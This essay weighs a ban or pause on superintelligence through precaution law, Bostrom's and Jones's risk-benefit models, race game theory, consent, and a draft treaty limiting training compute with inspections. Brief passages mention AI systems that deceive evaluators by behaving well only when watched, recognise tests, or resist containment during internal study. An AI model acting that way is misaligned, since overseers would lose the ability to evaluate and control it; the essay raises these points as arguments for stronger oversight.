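In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, and may not wait for scientific certainty before doing so. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on human rights law, which requires states to take positive steps to protect the right to life.

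The first step is contested. The United States, for example, has long denied that the precautionary principle is a binding rule of general international law. If the argument succeeds, it establishes an obligation to regulate, which is much weaker than an obligation to prohibit. A government could try to meet the obligation to regulate with compulsory testing, licensing, or a power to stop dangerous training. To establish an obligation to prohibit, somebody would have to show that these measures could not reduce the danger enough.

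Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, give more support to a ban. Nobody has a reliable probability for a disaster caused by superintelligence, and extinction is unacceptable by any standard. The remaining conditions are harder to meet. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the catastrophe is realistic in the form described by people who warn of it, and many people care greatly about the medicines and wealth that very capable AI might bring. Sunstein's objection also applies, because a ban has its own dangers, including that a less careful country might continue development.

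All three proposals still put the burden of proof on developers, and Sachs's reasons for doing so apply to AI companies too. Unlike ordinary strong precaution, the bills give developers of superintelligence no way to meet that burden. A drug company can apply for approval, but under either bill a developer with excellent evidence of safety would have to persuade lawmakers to change the law.

### Resilience, licensing and pacing

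Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting access to advanced AI. They expect such controls to be hard to enforce and to concentrate the technology in a few companies, leaving society badly prepared if the controls fail. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, email providers can filter fraudulent messages whether or not a model wrote them, whereas a request for an innocent-looking email often contains no evidence of what the user will do with the email.

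They also expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, which would leave time to learn from mistakes. The rapid progress of 2026 does not refute them, since inventing a capable system is different from putting it to use across an economy. But an AI can break into a company's network even if that company has never adopted it. Resilience is a good answer to fraud and many other harms that people can survive and study, but not to an irreversible loss of control, so the case for relying on it depends on whether such a loss can happen.

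Several American lawmakers prefer to judge systems case by case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring a licence before release. This is close to Sachs's version of precaution, and it would test whether official safeguards work before anyone concludes that they can't.

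A licence required only before release does not cover the dangers a model can pose while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The regulator also needs tests that a deceptive system cannot pass by behaving well only when watched. The British draft partly addresses this by letting inspectors test systems without the company observing, though a capable system might still recognise the test.

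Others want to postpone the decision on a ban. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research institute RAND under which the United States would preserve its options because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. The country would invest in safety research, tracking computing power, ways of verifying international agreements and emergency plans. Most of these would be useful whether or not governments later chose a ban. But a government that waits too long may lose the chance to prevent a dangerous system, because companies may already have built one.

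Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to gain time in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI act as its developers intend).

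Amodei's plan would leave current products on the market and slow the step that both bills treat as most dangerous, the use of AI to build better AI. His company has an obvious interest in rules that let it continue, though the power to block training would limit that advantage if officials were independent enough to use it. A fixed waiting period is harder to justify. The protection is worth the short delay if evaluators can find the dangerous behaviour in three months, but if they cannot, the developer will face the same risk on day 91 unless the rules require evidence of safety before work resumes.

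## Weighing the danger of superintelligence against the cost of forgoing it

Unlike a ban on mirror bacteria, a ban on superintelligence might deprive people of large benefits, because those who want to build it expect it to cure diseases and slow ageing. This makes premise 4 of the argument from failed governance, that the loss from going without the technology is acceptable, much harder to defend for AI. People also disagree about who may accept the danger on everyone else's behalf.

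*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure what would be lost by forgoing superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI development often make, since a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. If he is right, maximin is little help, because neither building superintelligence nor forgoing it guarantees an acceptable result.

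### Forty years or 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either build superintelligence now or never build it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

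If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to one third.

These limits assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years at 3 per cent a year. For someone with a constant yearly risk of death *m*, the remaining years are then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03). In the 1,400-year case, that is 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it, so the limit drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. In the 60-year case it drops from a third to about 15 per cent. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit in the 1,400-year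 case would rise to about 72 per cent.

The limit also differs from person to person. Suppose superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years. Someone with five years left could gain from it if the danger were below 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left could gain only if it were below 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore mean developing it faster.

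### How long to wait

People do not have to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's second model, safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous each year, but people go on dying while they wait. The model gives a simple stopping rule. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which the danger falls, waiting is worthwhile as long as the danger is above

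(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets the annual risk of death, *m*₀, at 2.5 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If the danger from superintelligence falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile only while that danger is above about 19 per cent. Someone who starts with a danger of 20 per cent should therefore wait only eight months.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay changes with other assumptions. These are the results when the danger falls by 10 per cent a year.

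| Version of the model | Danger now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, and later life twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, but each extra year adds less than the one before | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

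Slow safety research does not always justify a longer wait. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, building at once is best in the first version of the model, because waiting reduces the danger too little. If the danger halves every year, a wait of just under four years lowers it to about 3 per cent. The longest delays occur when the rate of progress is between these two, or when the danger is extreme.

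The danger can still be very large after the best delay. In the last version in the table, people who start with a risk of 20 per cent or more would go ahead when the chance that everyone dies is still between 18 and 22 per cent.

Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. His model has 2.5 per cent of people dying every year because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. The actual rate is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population, or about 62 million people a year at 170,000 deaths a day. With that rate, the break-even danger in the 10 per cent case would be about 6 per cent at first instead of 19. The break-even level would rise as people aged, but someone starting with a danger of 20 per cent would still wait years rather than months.

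### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom's preferred strategy comes from a third model, which separates the time before anyone can build a superintelligent system from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system. In his scenarios, the danger falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months of the pause and 25 per cent a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent a year and eventually to 2 per cent.

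With those rates, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In one scenario, the system would be ready in five years, the danger starts at 20 per cent, and safety research before then lowers it by 5 per cent a year, which makes the best pause about nine months. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would be to get the system as soon as possible, study it for 1.3 years and release it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's summary of the strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the system quickly and then taking time before releasing it.

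The case for hurrying depends on two assumptions: that there will be a burst of progress, and that the danger comes only with release. Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly found their strongest internal models hard to contain, which suggests that a system might do serious harm while researchers are still studying it.

Bostrom also considers safety tests, with the length of the pause depending on their results instead of being fixed. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average danger at release from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years because systems that keep passing are released early. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge act on the results. Anyone who accepts premise 3, that safeguards will keep failing, has reason to doubt that those people would do so.

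Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the wealth AI could bring against the risk of human extinction. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and society has to decide how many years to keep using it. Jones says he made up the extinction figures to illustrate the trade-off.

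Whether superintelligence is worth the danger depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or roughly six times average consumption. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the extinction rate, which is 10/1, or 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises until another year of AI is no longer worth the danger.

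How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives, which economists call the curvature of utility. Jones measures it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not start at all, even when γ is 1.

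In a second model, the chance of extinction arises only once, at the start, and AI also lowers the death rate. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
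| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years would justify a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how long people can expect to live. Economists usually assume that γ is at least 1. Jones finds the results at 1 or below unappealing because any risk short of certain extinction would then be acceptable in return for infinite consumption.

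Together the two authors' models narrow the dispute over premise 4. If superintelligence would mainly make people richer, going without it is easy to accept at any risk above a few per cent. Taking a much larger risk makes sense only if superintelligence would also make people live far longer and they could not get the same medicine more safely.

### When a pause to learn is worthwhile

Bostrom and Jones ask how much danger to accept, while the economist Li Gan asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how well safety research works. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting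 group.

The regulator wants to keep the danger below a monthly ceiling (about 5 per cent for the three leading companies together) and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger has to halve nearly six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

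One workable policy is for the company to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the development path it would otherwise have taken. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and most of the rest can support safety research. Even if that research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

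Gan also works out when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose a month of research removes a fraction *m* of all later danger, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger of keeping the current system running. If development then continues as it would have without the pause, a month's pause lowers the total danger when *m* × *A* is greater than *w*. At the start of the scenario, *m* × *A* is about 0.12 and *w* is about 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. By month 16, the current system is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that an ordinary pause does more harm than good.

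Gan's scenario challenges Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. In it, a year's pause at the beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later pause does better. Pausing in month nine is best only if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. Even then, the later pause lowers the chance by only three percentage points more than an early one. Bostrom assumes a much larger burst of progress, which would favour a later pause, but nobody has measured how better systems affect safety research.

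### People who do not exist yet

Critics mainly object that Bostrom's paper leaves out everyone who has not been born. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström finds this uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. One participant in an online discussion of the paper added that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have bet everything on tiny chances of immortality.

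Bostrom replied there that he was not claiming this was the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", whose members each represent a different moral theory, and thinks philosophers can usefully work out what each theory implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on people alive today than on people in the distant future. But public bodies do not ignore later generations, as the Flowers commission's stand on nuclear waste showed.

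Even a modest concern for future people changes Bostrom's results. If the danger starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about themselves would wait eight months and accept a danger of about 19 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost eleven years, and the danger would fall to about 6 per cent.

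The change is larger if the only aim is for humanity to survive. The risk of waiting is then that something else destroys humanity first. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year and superintelligence would remove it, the break-even danger under the same stopping rule would be about 1 per cent.

Counting future people can also favour taking the risk. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable danger if AI only raises consumption, but if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable danger can rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. This assumes that a society without AI would never find another way to lower its death rate. If it eventually could, through ordinary medicine or a safer AI, going ahead early would put all those generations at risk for a benefit that most of them might have had anyway.

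### The promise of longer lives

Bostrom's results depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years, which rests on a prediction about medicine that nobody can test. But halving the figure would only lower the limit in his simplest model from 97 to 94 per cent. Even a small chance of such long lives would keep the limit high. If superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gave them 60, the average would be 194 years and the limit would still be about 79 per cent.

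Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He accounts for this by valuing each extra year somewhat less than the one before, which lengthens the delays but does not change the overall pattern.

He rejects the stronger claim that life beyond about seventy adds little. He is imagining old people with restored health, whereas people may believe the claim because old age now often brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it gives little indication of whether they would risk everyone else's life to extend their own.

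Other participants in the discussion thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of living longer that don't depend on superintelligence. He does model such a breakthrough against ageing and finds that it would justify longer delays, but he does not estimate how likely it is. One participant also raised cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer, but he thought cryonics faced formidable social obstacles and noted that research on ageing had been slow.

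Premise 4 depends heavily on how likely such a breakthrough is. A ban that still let companies build specialised AI for drug discovery would give up less than Bostrom's comparison suggests, though nobody knows how much less. A delay is also easier to defend than a permanent ban, because most people alive today would still be alive in ten years to benefit from a safer system.

### What people would choose

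A calculation of life expectancy also leaves out things people care about. One participant in the discussion mentioned the wish for one's children to be happy, for the world not to end, and for a world one understands. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours speed. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of human survival that he had set aside. He thought AI might help people understand the world better, since most of them already rely on technology they do not understand.

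Another participant noticed that the calculation gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. If the surviving 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Almost everyone would refuse to kill most of humanity for that gain. Jones's model has the same feature, and he accepts that many people regard the two cases differently, which could justify more caution.

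Evidence about people's views is thin, and their answers depend heavily on the question. When the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people in Britain and the United States about human extinction, most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. More did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. Bostrom's focus on people alive today may therefore be closer than his critics suppose to many people's first reaction, but further from what those people think after reflection.

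### Consent

Even a gamble with good odds may be wrong if the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies, Häggström argues, are exposing eight billion people to a danger without asking.

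Häggström also discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström does not give his, but says it is far below the present danger. He warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because if every release had a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

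In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse. Häggström accepts that this cannot work for a technology that affects everyone, because a single refusal would stop it. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand well. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that "a solid majority of the world's population" should agree first, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

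In the online discussion, Bostrom replied to a similar complaint about his surgery comparison. He said that the patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options, and that someone can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He added that the process that actually decides the matter will probably not be the most legitimate one. His reply answers the objection that his method denies people a choice, but it does not justify letting a few companies decide.

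*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth and extinction, raises the possibility that the people now making the decision are also unusually willing to take risks. In Jones's model, the acceptable danger falls from 35 to 5 per cent when risk aversion (γ) rises from about 1 to 2, so the outcome could depend heavily on whose attitude to risk counts. Jones adds that poor people might accept more danger than rich people because they have more to gain from higher living standards. A vote among rich countries would therefore not show what the rest of the world wants.

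Requiring consent also has a drawback, because a majority could vote to make people who are dying now wait, without their agreement, for treatments that superintelligence might provide. Their claim is serious, but weaker than that of people who object to being put in danger, because nobody yet has the treatments to withhold, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a new threat. Consent is therefore a good reason for public control over the decision, even though the public might decide to go ahead.

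Polls give a partial idea of what the public would decide. In the American poll released with the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, most people wanted to wait for scientists to agree on safety. This is strong evidence that Americans have not consented to what the companies are doing. But the question left out what people might lose by waiting, so someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk in exchange for a cure for cancer could give the same answer as someone who would accept no risk. A better test of consent would state the odds, the expected benefits and the length of the delay, and would include people outside the United States.

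## Whether an agreement not to build superintelligence could hold

A public that refused to take the risk of building superintelligence would still face that risk if another country built it. Premise 5 of the argument from failed governance is that people can enforce a ban on a technology without creating a worse danger.

A ban that fails could be worse than no ban if only careful developers obey it. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing disaster if the most careful developer builds it, and 40 per cent if a careless one does. A ban removes the danger while it holds, but if it fails, only the careless developer is left to build superintelligence. With these invented figures, the ban would need more than a 75 per cent chance of holding to make people safer. The required chance is lower if careful developers can discover cheating early and respond, so a ban's value depends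 heavily on inspection.

### The race as a game

Critics of a ban usually argue that each country is better off racing, whatever the other does, even if both would be better off if they both stopped. One American critic warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote that warning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and argue that stopping can be in a country's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

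In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. If a pausing state wins, its system is safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version, losing to a state with a safe system is worth 0. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of size *C*.

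Under the paper's formulas, a state that races while an evenly matched rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time.

| First state | Second state | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 |

When *C* is 1, the critics are right. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. When *C* is 4, each state does best by copying the other. A mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to stop. This holds for *C* between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that range, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

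A large lead changes the result. If one state would win an even race 88 per cent of the time and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still has a good chance of winning, while the laggard has little hope unless it cuts corners.

A mutual pause is easier to sustain if losing matters less or the race's outcome is harder to predict. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once *C* exceeds 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win has about the same effect.

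Several of the assumptions favour a pause. The model treats a pause as perfectly safe, though the winner still ends up with superintelligence, so it assumes the time gained is enough to solve the problem of control. It has only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect more states would make restraint harder. They also assume the states choose only once, but over a long pause, each extra year of safety research may add less while the temptation to get ahead remains. A state that loses the race may also build its own system later, which would bring a second risk of disaster.

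The two governments may also disagree about *C*. If one believes that losing control would be a catastrophe and the other thinks the danger is exaggerated, they are playing different games. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023, the safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's executive order on AI. This evidence is fairly weak, because governments give up little by signing a declaration and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It shows that governments have heard the warnings, but not that any government would give up a lead because of them.

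### Stopping alone

One company's restraint has little effect on the overall pace of AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

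Waiting before using a new model for AI research does more. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They find that a 60-day wait would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Because the two estimates are not independent, their agreement is weak evidence that the forecasting model is right.

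These figures measure only lost time. The security and alignment work Anthropic planned for the six weeks could be worth far more than three days if it succeeds.

A country acting alone could gain more time, but not much. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Lifland thinks making the danger very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research immediately to show it is serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

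In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

### A draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for such tools is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American nonprofit, considers human extinction likely if AI development continues on its present course. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign their draft, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as a joint declaration by the United States and China.

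Those two countries would lead a coalition open to every state. They would initially be the only members of its executive council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the rules.

The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill and less than developers used for some models already on sale in 2025. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit operations, which anyone can count.

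Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, every country would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep running existing models. Inspectors might check that the chips are used only for this by connecting them with slow cables, since training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does.

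New chips would be easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find an existing cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They estimate that 1,000 hidden chips could pass the legal limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, which 10,000 chips could reach in about four months. The agreement would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a secret project on the scale of recent leading models, as long as such projects continue to need that much computing power.

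### Better algorithms

Projects may soon need much less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be below one chip, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. A single discovery can also equal about two years of this progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

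The draft therefore also restricts research. It would forbid work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on methods of training it across scattered sites, and on designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because a limit on computing power alone would fail within a few years.

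Restrictions on research would be the hardest part of an agreement to enforce. Large companies employ perhaps 5,000 of the relevant researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. But the paper acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a handful of people and ordinary computers.

Governments could also limit a more direct measure of a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss without more computing power, so this limit would catch gains that a cap on operations would miss. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write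 code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without exceeding the limit.

The draft is also dated. It concentrates on training because the models of 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. It warns that if models that could do this existed before the agreement began, inspectors would also have to control how people used them, which is much more intrusive. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies now believe they could be close to automating AI research.

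### How states have cheated

A country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspectors, as happened with biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme unilaterally in 1969. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the programme had existed.

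*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that none of the convention's 189 parties has ever withdrawn. Other arms treaties have failed more openly, but the lack of withdrawals doesn't show that every party has complied with this one, because a state that can cheat undetected has no need to leave.

| Treaty | Main checks | How a party broke or left it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Lists of warships and their tonnage | Some parties broke the limits, and Japan gave notice to end it |
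| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspections of nuclear sites | North Korea left in 2003 and later tested a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union kept a secret programme |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites and other intelligence | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Inspections and exchanges of data | Russia suspended its participation |

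Verifying an AI agreement would involve both the easy and the hard problems from this history. Large data centres are conspicuous, like missile silos, which inspectors have long experience of counting. Research on algorithms is more like biology, where harmless and forbidden work can look the same and a small team can do either.

The United States also lost little by giving up germ weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet germ weapons programme was a serious danger, but it did not give Moscow control over the United States. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a single state that cheated successfully could dominate the others, so inspections would have to be much better than those that have satisfied states before.

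The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and it would require countries to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the council must approve each such inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft also allows checks to be less intrusive at military and intelligence data centres, which are the obvious places to hide a secret project. Each country would have to rely on its own spies to make up for these gaps.

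### Rivals, enforcers and surveillance

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that stops China too. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would still lose its lead under such an agreement, but reply that a lead is worth little if nobody can control what the winner builds. Whether that persuades a government depends on its estimate of *C*.

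An agreement strong enough to stop everyone would give its enforcers great power. The United States and China would decide what AI the rest of the world could build, and could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. If a country persisted with banned AI development, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort air strikes on its data centres. A country that left the agreement would have to hand over or disable its large computing clusters. These threats might deter a small country, but bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. The agreement would therefore bind those two countries mainly through their fear of restarting the race to superintelligence.

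Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk", because the first company to control a superintelligence would give unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people. Two of the same authors were less emphatic in an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They compare ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium both under a halt and under light regulation like today's. They rate it as high only if the American government races for control. In their ratings, the advantage of a halt over light regulation comes from lower dangers of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war.

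The AI Futures Project's plan, as Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it, would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would make domination by one or two governments less likely, but inspectors would have more developers to watch.

Surveillance is the other worry. Developers of medium-sized models would have to show inspectors their code and training data, and some researchers would have to agree to be interviewed and have their employment monitored. Scher and colleagues answer that almost no private individuals own 16 H100 chips, so most people would notice nothing. They also argue that the limits on research help avoid wider surveillance, because without those limits officials would eventually have to monitor home computers. This is a good argument if the limits work, but if algorithms improve anyway, governments will be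 under pressure to monitor home computers too, and they will already have an inspection system in place.

### When the agreement should end

Supporters of a halt have paid much less attention to how it would end. Finke examined eight earlier sets of agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties, and found that none specified how to tell whether its purpose had been achieved. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

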